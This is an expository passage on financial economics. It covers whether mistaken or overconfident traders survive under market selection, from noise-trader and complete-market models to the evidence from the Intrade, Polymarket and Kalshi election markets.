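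For example, suppose a period is a generation, in which safe money doubles (r = 1), half of investors are noise traders, and b and s are both 0.5. With γ = 20, the fixed-supply asset sells for 0.625 on average instead of 1. The average noise trader holds 1.4 units and the average accurate investor 0.6. The extra 0.8 units would earn 0.3 more if noise traders always bought the same amount, but bad timing costs them 0.2, leaving an advantage of 0.1. The advantage exists only if b lies between 0.25 and 1, so pessimists and extreme optimists earn less than accurate investors. As in the 1991 model, an error raises returns only if it isn't too large.

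These noise traders misjudge the expected price, but De Long and colleagues note that they would still matter if they misjudged the variance instead. Investors' short horizon is more important. An accurate investor who lived forever could buy the cheap asset and sell the safe one short. The equal dividends would cancel, and the investor would never have to sell at a bad price. Even one such investor could push the cheap asset's price back to one.

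Closed-end funds provide some evidence of this kind of risk. They own a portfolio of traded shares, so investors can see what a fund is worth, yet funds often sell for considerably less. The discounts vary over time and tend to move together across funds. They also shrink considerably when a fund announces that investors will be able to redeem their shares at full value, since investors then no longer depend on what the next buyer will pay. This is evidence that noise traders move prices, but not that they outlast accurate investors.

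### Imitation and survival

De Long and colleagues themselves warned in 1990 that a higher expected return doesn't guarantee survival. Noise traders might have a small chance of enormous wealth but be poor "virtually for certain". The investor who holds 500% of his wealth in the risky asset is an extreme case. His expected return is 30 percentage points above the safe rate, but his wealth typically falls behind a safe account by 20 points a year.

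Investors in the 1990 model live for only two periods, so they can't accumulate wealth over many generations. De Long and colleagues instead let a few new investors in each generation switch to whichever strategy had recently earned more. In the numerical example, noise traders earn more than accurate investors only if they make up over 40% of the population. Above that share they tend to take over, and below it they tend to disappear. When dividends are also uncertain, accurate investors bet less aggressively, and the noise traders' expected long-run share stays above zero if imitation is slow enough.

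If new investors instead copy the strategy with the higher realised utility, which takes risk into account, noise traders nearly disappear. De Long and colleagues think that choosing by raw returns is more realistic, because people often credit skill for returns that are a reward for taking risk.

### What fixed prices leave out

In the 1990 model, noise traders affect prices but wealth does not accumulate over the long run, while in the 1991 model wealth accumulates but prices are fixed. De Long and colleagues said in 1990 that they had found no tractable way to combine price effects with wealth accumulation. So in 1991 they concluded only that the case against noise traders' long-run survival is less clear-cut than economists usually suppose.

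The main objection to the 1991 result is that fixed prices remove much of the cost of being wrong. In a real market, overconfident investors who want more of an asset push up its price, which lowers their future returns and lets accurate investors sell to them at a better price. Ignoring this effect may be reasonable while noise traders are poor, but it makes little sense once they own nearly everything, as the model predicts they will.

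Suppose the investors in the single-asset example who perceive only a third of the variance now own almost all the wealth. Each would like to hold 150% of their wealth in the asset, but hardly anyone is left to lend to them. If they can borrow only from other investors, the price has to rise until the excess return falls from 6% to 4%, at which point they are content to hold 100%. An accurate investor would then hold 33%. Before spending, the overconfident investors' advantage shrinks from 2 percentage points a year to 0.9.

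Here the higher price weakens the advantage but doesn't reverse it. However, the calculation changes only the average return and still treats accurate investors as too small to affect prices. Even a nearly broke trader can move prices, and Kogan and colleagues found that assuming fixed prices therefore gives the wrong answer about who survives for some degrees of optimism.

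## Market selection in a full economy

In the fixed-price noise-trader model, overconfident investors could outgrow accurate ones partly because their purchases never moved prices. In a model of a whole economy, every buyer needs a seller, and traders also decide how much to consume and save. If traders can bet on everything they disagree about, overconfident ones lose nearly all their wealth to accurate ones who are equally patient. In economies where these conditions don't hold, overconfident traders may survive or even dominate, for reasons that vary.

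### Patience and accuracy

An Arrow security pays one unit of goods in one state, such as a storm hitting, and nothing in the others. Markets are complete if traders can buy such a security for every state or build one from other assets. The storm market is complete if one share pays on a hit and another pays on a miss. But if a storm can be weak or strong and every share pays the same for both, the market is incomplete, because nobody can bet on a storm's strength.

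Traders in the standard model live forever and receive some goods in every period. Each has a discount factor, β, which measures patience. A trader with β = 0.96 cares 96% as much about next year's satisfaction as about this year's. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that if traders in such an economy are equally patient and markets are complete, only those with correct expectations survive. Blume and Easley extended this to any economy with complete markets in which the total supply of goods stays between fixed limits.

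In the simplest case, each state has the same chance in every period and traders never change their beliefs. A trader's fate then depends on a survival index:

s = ln β − relative entropy of the trader's belief

Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. If the true chance of a storm is 0.5, three traders might compare as follows.

| Belief | Discount factor | ln β | Relative entropy | Survival index |
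|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (accurate) | 0.96 | −0.041 | 0 | −0.041 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | −0.010 | 0.020 | −0.030 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | −0.010 | 0.087 | −0.097 |

The trader who believes 0.6 eventually owns nearly everything, even though the other trader's belief is accurate. With logarithmic utility, he consumes 1% of his wealth each year and she consumes 4%. Saving more gains him about 3.1% a year on her, while his bad bets cost him only 2.0%. In the long run, the price of a storm share therefore implies a chance of 0.6. The process is slow, and if they start with equal wealth, she still has about a 5% chance of being richer after 1,000 years.

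Patience can make up only for modest errors. With these two discount factors, the patient trader outlasts an accurate one only if his belief lies between about 0.38 and 0.62. If his belief were 0.95, he would outlast her only if her discount factor were below 0.43, meaning that she cared less than half as much about next year as about this one.

Attitudes to risk don't appear in the index. To see why, let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities that two traders gave in advance to everything that has happened up to period t. Let u₁′ and u₂′ be their marginal utilities, meaning the satisfaction each would get from one more unit of goods. When markets are complete, the traders exchange securities until

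u₁′ / u₂′ = K × (β₂ / β₁)ᵗ × P₂ / P₁

where K is a constant that depends on their starting wealth. The logarithm of the right-hand side grows on average by s₂ − s₁ per period. If the second trader has the higher index, the ratio therefore grows without limit. Her marginal utility can't fall to zero, because the supply of goods is limited and she can't consume more than all of it. The first trader's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if his consumption shrinks towards zero.

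Risk aversion affects only the speed of selection. If both traders have a relative risk aversion of 3, the logarithm of the ratio of their consumption moves a third as fast as it would with logarithmic utility. A trader who gives an event a probability of 0.95 when the true probability is 0.6 then falls behind an equally patient, accurate trader by 0.185 a round on this log scale, instead of 0.556.

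The market also selects among traders who learn. If they are equally patient Bayesians who all consider the true model possible, those who estimate fewer parameters drive out those who estimate more. Under logarithmic utility, a trader who estimates two more parameters than a rival has roughly 1/1,000 of the rival's wealth after 1,000 periods, up to a constant factor. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to a theorem by Blume and Easley about when a trader vanishes. The counterexample applies when traders learn and differ in patience. The index for fixed beliefs follows from the law of large numbers and doesn't rely on that theorem.

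### Growth and ties

If the economy keeps growing, attitudes to risk matter again. For traders with constant relative risk aversion γ and an economy growing at rate g, Blume and Easley derive an index that amounts to

ln β − relative entropy − γg

Suppose growth is 2% a year, the true chance of a storm is still 0.5, and two traders are equally patient. The accurate one has a risk aversion of 3, so she loses 0.06 from her index. The other believes the chance is 0.6 but has a risk aversion of 1, so he loses only 0.04 and comes to dominate. His advantage has little to do with risk, and Blume and Easley point out that the same thing would happen in an economy with no uncertainty. In this model, people with high risk aversion also dislike changes in consumption over time, so when they expect to be richer later, they spend more now and save less. Hongjun Yan built an index of this kind in 2008.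 Borovička (2011) explains in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* that if everyone has the same preferences, the index again favours whoever's beliefs are closest to the truth.

Traders can also tie for the highest index. Suppose two equally patient traders put the probability of an event at 0.4 and 0.6, and the true probability is 0.5. The logarithm of their wealth ratio then follows the same random walk that made Bayesian weights swing between two equally wrong coin models, so both traders survive but the price never settles.

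With four or more states, the only accurate trader can vanish even if she ties for the highest index. Suppose four states are equally likely, and each of four traders gives a different state a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.2. All four have a discount factor of 0.99. A fifth trader has correct beliefs and a discount factor of about 0.942, which gives her the same index. She is richer than the others only while all four states have occurred about equally often. *The Market Organism* shows that this balance eventually ends for good, because a random walk in three or more dimensions leaves any neighbourhood of its starting point and never returns. The accurate trader then vanishes, and the price reflects the beliefs of whichever mistaken traders have recently been lucky. An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but the example shows that having the highest index isn't always enough to survive.

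### Moderate optimists and nearly broke pessimists

In the model of Kogan and colleagues, an accurate trader's share of wealth can shrink toward zero even though markets are complete and all traders have the same preferences. The economy has one share, which pays a single dividend on a distant final date, and traders consume nothing before then. One trader knows the true growth rate of the dividend, and the other misjudges it by a constant amount. They start with equal wealth and have the same risk aversion, γ.

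When γ is above one, the mistaken trader comes to dominate if he overestimates yearly growth by less than 2(γ − 1)σ², where σ is the dividend's volatility. With γ = 3 and a volatility of 18%, the limit is 13 percentage points. The table compares this result with that of the fixed-price argument for the same traders.

| Error about yearly growth, in points | Survivors if the poorer trader can't affect prices | Survivors in the full model |
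|---|---|---|
| Any underestimate | Accurate trader | Accurate trader |
| Overestimate of up to 7.8 | Optimist | Optimist |
| 7.8 to 13 | Both | Optimist |
| 13 to 39 | Both | Accurate trader |
| Above 39 | Accurate trader | Accurate trader |

A moderate optimist pushes up the price of securities that pay in good times, which makes securities that pay in bad times relatively cheap. The accurate trader buys the cheap ones and gives up wealth in good times, some of which are quite likely, so the optimist usually ends up richer. A strong optimist gives up wealth in most ordinary conditions to bet on extraordinary booms, so he usually ends up poorer.

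This doesn't contradict Sandroni's result, because nobody in the model spends anything before the end. If people consumed every year, an optimist with γ above one would also spend more because he expects to be rich, and he would lose more through the extra spending than he earned from his bolder investments.

In the same model, a trader can still influence prices after losing nearly all his wealth. The nearly broke pessimist in the earlier example had logarithmic utility and underestimated growth by about 13 points a year, in an economy with a dividend volatility of 18%. Kogan and colleagues prove that, in the limit of a long-lived economy, such a trader has a substantial effect on the share price for the first third of the economy's life, although his share of the wealth becomes negligible long before that third ends. A pessimist whose error was half as large would keep his influence for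 the first half.

The pessimist's bets on disasters can move prices even when he has little wealth, because a disaster leaves few goods. If a trader with little wealth buys securities that pay only if total consumption turns out to be C, each dollar he spends raises the price of goods in that state, per unit of probability, by 1/C. A dollar therefore moves this price a hundred times as much in a disaster that leaves a hundredth of the usual goods. In a version of the model with a 30-year horizon, the pessimist's wealth after 20 typical years is about half a percent of the accurate trader's, but he still changes the prices of disaster securities a great deal. Kogan and colleagues report that in related work they found the reverse, mistaken traders who survive without affecting prices.

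### Missing markets

In the complete-market models, accurate traders take wealth from mistaken ones by betting against them. If there is no market for the relevant bet, wealth may instead go to whoever saves most.

In an example by Blume and Easley, two traders can save only by buying one asset, which doubles in value every period. One trader knows this, and the other always expects it to triple. Both have a risk aversion of one half, and given the example's discount factor, each saves a fraction of his wealth equal to one eighth of the growth factor he expects. The accurate trader therefore saves 25% of his wealth each period, and the optimist saves 37.5%. Both earn the same return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's grows by 50% each period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has less than 2% of the total after ten periods. He can't profit from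 the optimist's mistake because no security pays only if the asset doubles or only if it triples.

The example depends on how a higher expected return affects saving. If risk aversion were above one, the optimist would save less, because he would expect to need less saving to reach the same future wealth. A pessimist would then save too much and come to dominate the market. With logarithmic utility, the expected return doesn't affect how much either trader saves. So when markets are missing, a trader can gain an advantage from any mistake that leads to extra saving, not from confidence as such.

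Uncertainty can also have this effect. *Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov, 2013) compares someone who knows how the economy's income behaves with someone who is still learning this by Bayes' rule. The learner loses wealth when markets are complete but accumulates it when the two can trade only a risk-free bond. In the bond-only case, the better-informed person borrows up to the debt limit, and both survive.

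Precautionary saving is a plausible explanation. Suppose two people with logarithmic utility each have an income of $100 this year and will have either $100 or $50 next year. They value both years equally and earn no interest. The one who thinks the chance of the bad year is 10% saves about $4, and the one who thinks it is 30% saves about $11. If the true chance is 10%, the more worried person is the worse forecaster but saves more. In a complete market, the better-informed person could sell the more worried one insurance against the bad year and profit on average.

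Mistaken traders can also survive when their mistake doesn't change how they trade. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, prove that when markets are incomplete, any surviving trader could hold a range of beliefs, some of them wrong, and still make exactly the same trades. In the storm market without bets on strength, a trader might correctly give a hit a chance of 0.6 but think that only one hit in a thousand is strong, when in fact half of them are. If her income doesn't depend on a storm's strength, she can hold this belief forever without losing money because of it.

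They also show that impatient, mistaken traders can survive and affect prices. Suppose two traders have steady incomes, and the only asset is a share that pays $1 if a storm hits. The true chance is 0.5. An accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.96 would pay 0.96 × 0.5, or 48 cents. An impatient trader with a discount factor of 0.8 who believes the chance is 0.6 would also pay 48 cents, so they don't trade, and each keeps consuming their own income. If the impatient trader corrected her belief, she would value the share at only 40 cents and start selling, and the price would change. If there were also a share that pays $1 if no storm hits, she would value it at 32 cents and the accurate trader at 48. She would sell those shares to him and eventually lose her wealth. In this example, the mistaken trader survives because she doesn't bet against anyone, and she still affects the price even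 though she gains little.

In a credit market, the winners may change with the business cycle. *The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth* (Datta and Sethi, 2023) models an economy with only cash and risky bonds. Wealth moves towards optimists while borrowers repay their loans, and towards pessimists after widespread default. Total borrowing rises after good periods, so the optimists' influence and debt increase together.

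### Attitudes to risk and to time

The standard models use one number, γ, for both dislike of risk and reluctance to let consumption vary over time. Economists measure the second by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. If a person has an elasticity of 2 and the interest rate rises by one point, she plans for her consumption to grow two points faster a year. In the standard models this elasticity has to equal 1/γ, so someone who dislikes risk must also respond weakly to interest rates. Recursive preferences, which economists use widely to study asset prices, let the two attitudes vary independently.

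Borovička found that this makes market selection much less reliable, even with complete markets and identical preferences. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on the version he published in 2020, splits the change in the traders' relative wealth into three channels. The risk-premium channel favours traders who hold more of an asset with a positive excess return, or who sell an overpriced one short. The volatility channel works against traders with extreme holdings. The saving channel favours traders who spend a smaller share of their wealth.

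Suppose the economy's growth has a volatility of 2% a year, both traders have a risk aversion of 5, and one overestimates growth by half a percentage point a year. The table shows how fast a nearly broke trader's wealth grows relative to the other's, in percentage points a year.

| Channel | Optimist nearly broke, elasticity 0.2 | Optimist nearly broke, elasticity 2 | Accurate trader nearly broke, elasticity 2 |
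|---|---|---|---|
| Risk premium | +0.500 | +0.500 | +0.750 |
| Volatility | −0.225 | −0.225 | −0.025 |
| Saving | −0.900 | +1.125 | +0.125 |
| Total | −0.625 | +1.400 | +0.850 |

An elasticity of 0.2 gives the standard case, since 0.2 is 1/5. A nearly broke optimist borrows to hold 350% of his wealth in the risky asset, and he earns slightly more than the accurate trader even after the volatility penalty. But expecting high returns also makes him spend more, so he falls further behind. With an elasticity of 2, the same expectation makes him save more, and he recovers.

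The accurate trader also recovers when she is nearly broke. By then the optimist has pushed the asset's price so high that its expected return is below the safe rate, so the accurate trader profits by selling it short. Both traders therefore survive, and their shares of the wealth keep fluctuating.

The two traders can coexist in this way only if risk aversion (γ) is greater than the inverse of the elasticity. If it is smaller, in some economies either trader may come to dominate, depending on who is lucky early on. Very high risk aversion favours the optimist. With an elasticity of about 1.5 and the same error, he drives out the accurate trader once γ exceeds 10.7. Pessimists can also survive, but under a much narrower range of preferences.

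When the optimist's error is very large compared with the economy's volatility, he never dominates, but he survives if the elasticity is above 1 + 1/γ, which is 1.2 when γ is 5. He loses heavily on his investments but saves even more heavily, because he expects very high returns on the next ones. This works only if both traders are impatient enough to start with a high rate of spending, so that the optimist has spending to cut.

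The assumption that these traders never learn is more plausible for small errors than for large ones. An error of half a point is hard to detect when yearly growth has a volatility of two points. It would take 64 years of data for the error to reach twice the standard error of the estimated growth rate. The extreme optimist, however, could discover his mistake within a few years.

### Lucky crowds and modest traders

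A very large crowd can keep prices accurate even if each of its members forecasts badly. Suppose a storm hits half the time, and each member randomly assigns it a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1 in each round. The members compete with an accurate trader, and everyone has logarithmic utility and is equally patient. Each round multiplies the wealth of the members who guessed right by 1.8 and that of the others by 0.2. Each member's log wealth therefore falls behind the accurate trader's by an average of 0.51 nats per round.

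In an infinite crowd, the wealth-weighted average belief would stay at 0.5, because the lucky members' next guesses would be as random as everyone else's. The crowd as a whole would lose nothing and the price would be exactly right, even though people with no skill could own most of the wealth. As with the overconfident coin bettors, a finite crowd eventually runs out of lucky members, here after about 19 rounds with a thousand members and 38 with a million. Until then, traders' wealth is a poor measure of their skill, and an accurate price doesn't show that skilled traders set it.

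In the long run, selection makes the market price converge to the belief of the most accurate trader, so selection alone can't make the market more accurate than that trader. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* shows that the price becomes more accurate than any individual trader if traders also learn from it, by naively adjusting their beliefs towards the market price.

Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.5, one trader believes it is 0.3, and another believes it is 0.6. If both bet the full Kelly stake, the second trader takes all the wealth and the price goes to 0.6. If they instead bet fractional Kelly, with each giving 10% weight to her own belief and 90% to the price, both survive. When the price is too high, the first trader's adjusted belief is closer to the truth, so she gains wealth and pulls the price down. When it is too low, the second trader gains wealth and pushes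 it up. The price ends up fluctuating around 0.506, typically within about three percentage points. Both traders are needed to keep it there, because their errors have opposite signs.

### How long selection takes

Even where selection works, it can be extremely slow. Yan and others proved that the trader with the more accurate beliefs dominates in the standard economy. In QuantEcon's example of that economy, one trader's estimate of yearly growth is off by a tenth of growth's volatility, or 0.2 percentage points if volatility is 2%. If he and an accurate trader start with equal weight, the accurate trader has a 76% chance of being ahead after 200 years, 94% after 1,000 and 99% after 2,000.

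The table gives the number of years a typical mistaken trader's share of total consumption takes to fall from one half to one quarter in the same model, again with a volatility of 2%.

| Error about yearly growth, in points | Risk aversion of 1 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 220 | 660 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 105 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 26 |

How quickly a mistaken trader loses his share depends only on the size of his error relative to the volatility. If the volatility were 18%, as in Kogan and colleagues' examples, a trader with an error nine times as large would lose his share at the same rate. He could overestimate growth by 1.8 points a year and take two centuries or more to lose half his share.

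Selection was much faster in the betting market because each bet provided far more information. The bettor who believed 0.95 lost 0.556 nats per bet, while the trader with the smallest error in the table lost 0.005 nats per year. A market that settled many independent bets a day could correct such small errors in months, but an economy provides only one observation of annual growth each year.

### Where the two sides agree

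Most of the dispute is about which assumptions describe real markets, since the theorems on both sides can be true. Those who argue that noise traders survive have to accept that in a complete market with a limited supply of goods, standard preferences and equal patience, persistently mistaken traders vanish if an accurate one is present. Blume and Easley accept that this may fail when markets are incomplete, and they describe missing markets as the simplest argument for the survival of noise traders, one that writers on noise traders had overlooked.

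Some researchers who study selection think markets are sometimes better left incomplete. When two people disagree, both may welcome a bet because each expects to win, although at least one must be wrong. Complete markets let them keep betting until the more mistaken one has almost nothing left. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to judge welfare when beliefs differ, and describes circumstances in which borrowing limits, transaction costs or missing markets are desirable. Such restrictions protect mistaken traders from ruin but also preserve their influence on prices.

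An accurate market also doesn't prove that selection is at work. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley suggest that election prediction markets may be accurate at least as much because traders learn from prices as because mistaken traders lose their money. They think this learning matters less in large financial markets, where people trade for so many reasons that it is hard to infer from prices what others know.

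## Large mistaken bettors in real prediction markets

In the ideal market of Kelly bettors, a rich but badly mistaken trader loses control of the price within a few rounds. Two people have made bets on American elections large enough to show how closely real markets resemble this ideal. One lost almost $7 million betting on Mitt Romney in 2012, and the other won roughly $85 million betting on Donald Trump in 2024.

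### The Romney trader on Intrade

Intrade was an online exchange where a contract on Mitt Romney or Barack Obama paid $10 if that candidate won. In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) studied every transaction in Intrade's 2012 presidential market, about 287,000 trades by 6,300 anonymous accounts over two years. One account placed more than a third of all bets on Romney to win and about a fifth of all bets on Obama to lose. Its owner never bet the other way, held almost everything until the end and lost $6,882,186. The next-largest loss was about $150,000.

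In the last few months of the campaign, Obama's price was 5 to 10 percentage points lower on Intrade than on Betfair, a larger exchange. It isn't clear how much of that gap this trader caused, but his effect on Election Day is plain. That afternoon, Intrade's order book held bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28% to 30% of face value, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70% or 71%. Nobody could push Obama's price above 71% without buying all of those Obama contracts.

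While Obama's price on Betfair rose with the news, his price on Intrade hardly moved for hours. In the 90 minutes after 7:30pm, the trader spent over $375,000 to hold it there. When he withdrew at about 9pm, the price jumped to Betfair's level. He came back an hour later to support Romney at a much lower price, and the two prices diverged again.

Rothschild and Sethi considered three explanations. The trader may have believed that Romney was underpriced. In that case he should have bought the same bet for less on Betfair, although Betfair was harder to use, especially for Americans.

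He may also have been hedging. In 2004, share prices fell when leaked exit polls suggested that George W. Bush would lose. If that pattern still held, an investor who stood to lose money if shares rose could have bet on the Republican as insurance. But the link seems to have disappeared by 2012. During Obama's poor first debate, his price dropped from about 71% to 66%, and share-index futures fell slightly instead of rising as they would have under the 2004 pattern. He could still have been hedging against some narrower risk.

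Rothschild and Sethi find manipulation more plausible. A higher price for Romney might have kept up donations, morale and turnout, and $7 million is small compared with the $2.6 billion spent on the 2012 presidential campaign. A huge standing order on election night also makes little sense for an ordinary speculator, since better-informed traders can take the other side as news arrives. The evidence is circumstantial, but the trader's money moved the price the same way whatever his motive.

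### Théo on Polymarket

Polymarket is an offshore exchange whose users pay in cryptocurrency. In 2024 a French trader known as Théo bet about $30 million there on Trump, which he said was most of his liquid assets. Fortune (2024) named four of his accounts. According to Sherwood News, they held roughly a quarter of all the Electoral College bets on Trump and more than two fifths of the popular-vote bets on him, so Théo couldn't have sold without crashing the price. Trump won both votes. Early estimates put Théo's profit at $40 million to $50 million. A blockchain-analysis firm later linked as many as 11 accounts to him and raised the estimate to over $85 million, as De Mott reports in *The Polymarket 'whale' actually made $85 million, far more than originally thought*.

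Sethi at first suspected manipulation here too, but withdrew the suggestion once Théo's identity and motive became known. Théo had noticed that Trump did better in polls that asked people how their neighbours would vote, and The Block reports that he commissioned his own poll to check.

In the final month, Trump's price averaged 59.5% on Polymarket, 2.4 points higher than on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and one to two points higher than on Betfair and at the bookmakers. Nobody has established how much of this gap Théo caused. It was smaller than the gap in 2012 even though he staked over four times as much, perhaps because bettors traded about $3.6 billion on Polymarket's presidential market, compared with about $230 million on the whole 2012 election at Intrade. However, the gap may understate his influence, because traders who exploited price differences between exchanges may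 have raised Trump's price on the others too.

### What a single result shows about skill

Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a bettor is skilled, meaning that the bets he picks at 60 cents win 80% of the time. If he isn't skilled, they win 60% of the time, as the price implies. After one win, the chance that he is skilled is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.13

So our confidence that Théo is skilled rises from 10% to 13%. Even if a skilled bettor were always right, it would rise only to 16%. The formula doesn't include the size of the stake, so winning $85 million is no better evidence of skill than winning $85. A bettor who won 80% of the time would typically need about 48 separate bets to raise our confidence from 10% to 90%. At one bet per presidential election, that would take nearly two centuries. Théo's winning bet on the popular vote adds less evidence than an unrelated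 win would, because a single polling error could have decided both bets.

The Romney trader's loss is equally weak evidence that he was mistaken. If Romney's true chance had been 40%, contracts at 30 cents on the dollar would have been a bargain, and the trader would still have lost six times in ten, compared with seven in ten if the price was right. He also paid more than the Betfair price for the same bet, which counts more heavily against him.

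A Kelly bettor puts half his wealth on a 60-cent contract only if he believes it has an 80% chance of paying out. Unless Théo had a great deal of other wealth, the size of his stake means he was either more confident than that or betting more than the Kelly rule allows. If Kamala Harris had won, the same bet, based on the same polls, would look like overconfidence.

### Who gains and who loses

Akey, Grégoire and colleagues analysed 588 million Polymarket trades in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026) and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. About 40% of users made money, according to Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026). Winners tended to post offers and wait, while losers tended to accept existing offers. Users who did well one month were somewhat more likely to do well the next, but Akey and colleagues caution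 that this might reflect sample selection rather than skill.

Gómez-Cram and colleagues tried to separate skill from luck by comparing each account's record with what it would have been if the direction of its trades had been random. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) gives the scale of their study as 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading. They classed 3.14% of accounts as skilled and concluded that this minority does most of the work of bringing new information into prices. Only 12% of the most profitable accounts showed real skill, as ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports. Most of the biggest winners had therefore gained money, and with it influence over later prices, without any skill that the test could detect. Even among the skilled accounts, only 44% still qualified in later data, according to LeCompte, in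 *Wisdom of a Few?*

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* uses Kalshi's records for the month before the 2024 election to group election traders by how often they traded, and finds a steep gradient across the groups.

| Trades per user | Share of users | Share of volume | Return per dollar traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
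| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

These returns partly reflect who won the election. In the main presidential contracts, users who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Harris, and the heaviest traders put 64% on Trump. But most of the money from traders with over 100 trades came from people who held positions on both sides. These people paid prices that proved fair on average.

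Bettors on Kalshi kept overpaying for cheap contracts even after thousands had settled. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) compared prices with outcomes for 46,282 Kalshi contracts between 2021 and April 2025. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. A modest error in probability is enough to cause large percentage losses on cheap contracts. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% of their money on average.

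Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) found in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* that Polymarket purchases at prices below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar in data from late 2022 to March 2026. This estimate is uncertain, and becomes a gain of 4.1 cents if related contracts are grouped into events and every event counts equally. However, the losses on individual contracts appeared at every level of experience, so practice doesn't seem to prevent them. The 10% of accounts that had favored longshots most in the past made 26.6% of the next month's cheap purchases.

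### Concentrated money and accurate prices

The top 1% of accounts on Polymarket supply 79.2% of the money, according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), which covers more than 3.1 million accounts. Whether this concentration improves prices depends on who the large bettors are. Rothschild and Sethi warn that prices lean towards the beliefs of the best-funded traders, who may not be the best informed.

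Prediction markets with concentrated money appear to have forecast the 2024 election well. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* measures accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. Over the last month of the national race, Polymarket scored 0.166 and Kalshi 0.185, while three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

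But this comparison also rests on a single election. Polymarket scored best because it had the highest price for Trump. A constant forecast of 59.5% for Trump scores 0.164 if he wins and 0.354 if Harris does, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way (lower is better). If Théo raised the price, he improved Polymarket's score whether or not he knew anything. Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states, but outcomes in those states tend to be correlated, so they are not seven independent tests.

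In 24 House districts where Kalshi traders had bet only $236,000 in total, a poll-based model was more accurate than the market, scoring 0.192 against Kalshi's 0.241 (lower is better). This suggests that markets are more accurate when more money is bet, although the comparison covers only six days. Across all Kalshi contracts, Bürgi and colleagues found that the longshot bias was somewhat stronger in the fifth of contracts with the least trading, but among the rest, more trading did not reduce it.

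### Why selection is weaker than in the models

Traders in the Kelly market can bet only their starting money and winnings, but real bettors can also draw on salaries and savings. Someone who loses 10% of his balance every month but deposits $100 a month can maintain a balance of about $1,000 indefinitely despite his bad forecasts. A newcomer with $30 million from another business has as much influence as a trader who earned $30 million by forecasting well. Winners can also withdraw their profits. The Romney trader's losses went to people who had bet against him, but that money had little chance to improve later Intrade prices because the exchange closed its American accounts in December 2012 and stopped trading in March 2013.

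Major markets, such as those on presidential elections, also settle rarely. In the two-trader Kelly market, a rich trader who put the probability at 0.95 when it was really 0.6 kept his lead for about eight rounds, or 32 years of presidential elections. With a belief of 0.8, he kept his lead for 44 rounds, or 176 years. Markets on tomorrow's temperature settle far more often, so mistaken bettors could lose their influence much faster there if they didn't top up their accounts.

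Fees leave small pricing errors uncorrected. In the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged anyone who accepted an offer about 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. A trader who correctly put the chance at 51% would have lost money on average by accepting that price, so had no reason to correct it. Position limits stop any one mistaken bettor from dominating, but they also restrain those who know better. PredictIt caps each trader at $850 per contract, so it would take about 35,000 traders at the cap to stake as much as Théo did. PredictIt scored 0.219 in the 2024 national race, worse than the uncapped markets but better than the poll-based models.

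Finally, accurate rivals have limited money. Suppose an Obama contract cost 70 cents on Intrade and 76 cents on Betfair. A trader could buy Obama on Intrade and bet against him on Betfair for 24 cents, paying 94 cents in total for a certain dollar. But the trader had to tie up that money across two exchanges, deal in two currencies and perhaps pay Betfair 2% to 5% of any winnings. On election night, exhausting the Romney trader's orders would have required more than $100,000, and nobody could transfer new funds to Intrade in time.

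Thin markets and risk discourage professionals too. Bettors on the median Kalshi contract staked only $8,982 in total. People who posted offers and bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, but with a standard deviation of 33%. Still, these markets favour selection more than traditional bookmakers do in one respect. Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* points out that bookmakers often limit or ban customers who keep winning, while Polymarket doesn't.

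### Mistaken money as bait

The economist Robin Hanson argues that manipulators should make prices more accurate. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which one trader wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know for certain. If they expect him to push the price up by five points, they allow for it, and a push of exactly that size has no effect. Only the unexpected part of a push moves the price, and that part averages zero. The more unpredictable he is, the more an informed trader can earn by betting against him, which gives traders more reason to gather information.

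Hanson's claim in Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators* is about average accuracy once other traders have had the chance to respond. He acknowledges that a manipulator's purchases push the price the wrong way if everyone else's actions stay the same. The claim applies just as well to a sincere bettor who is wrong, since informed traders profit from his errors in the same way.

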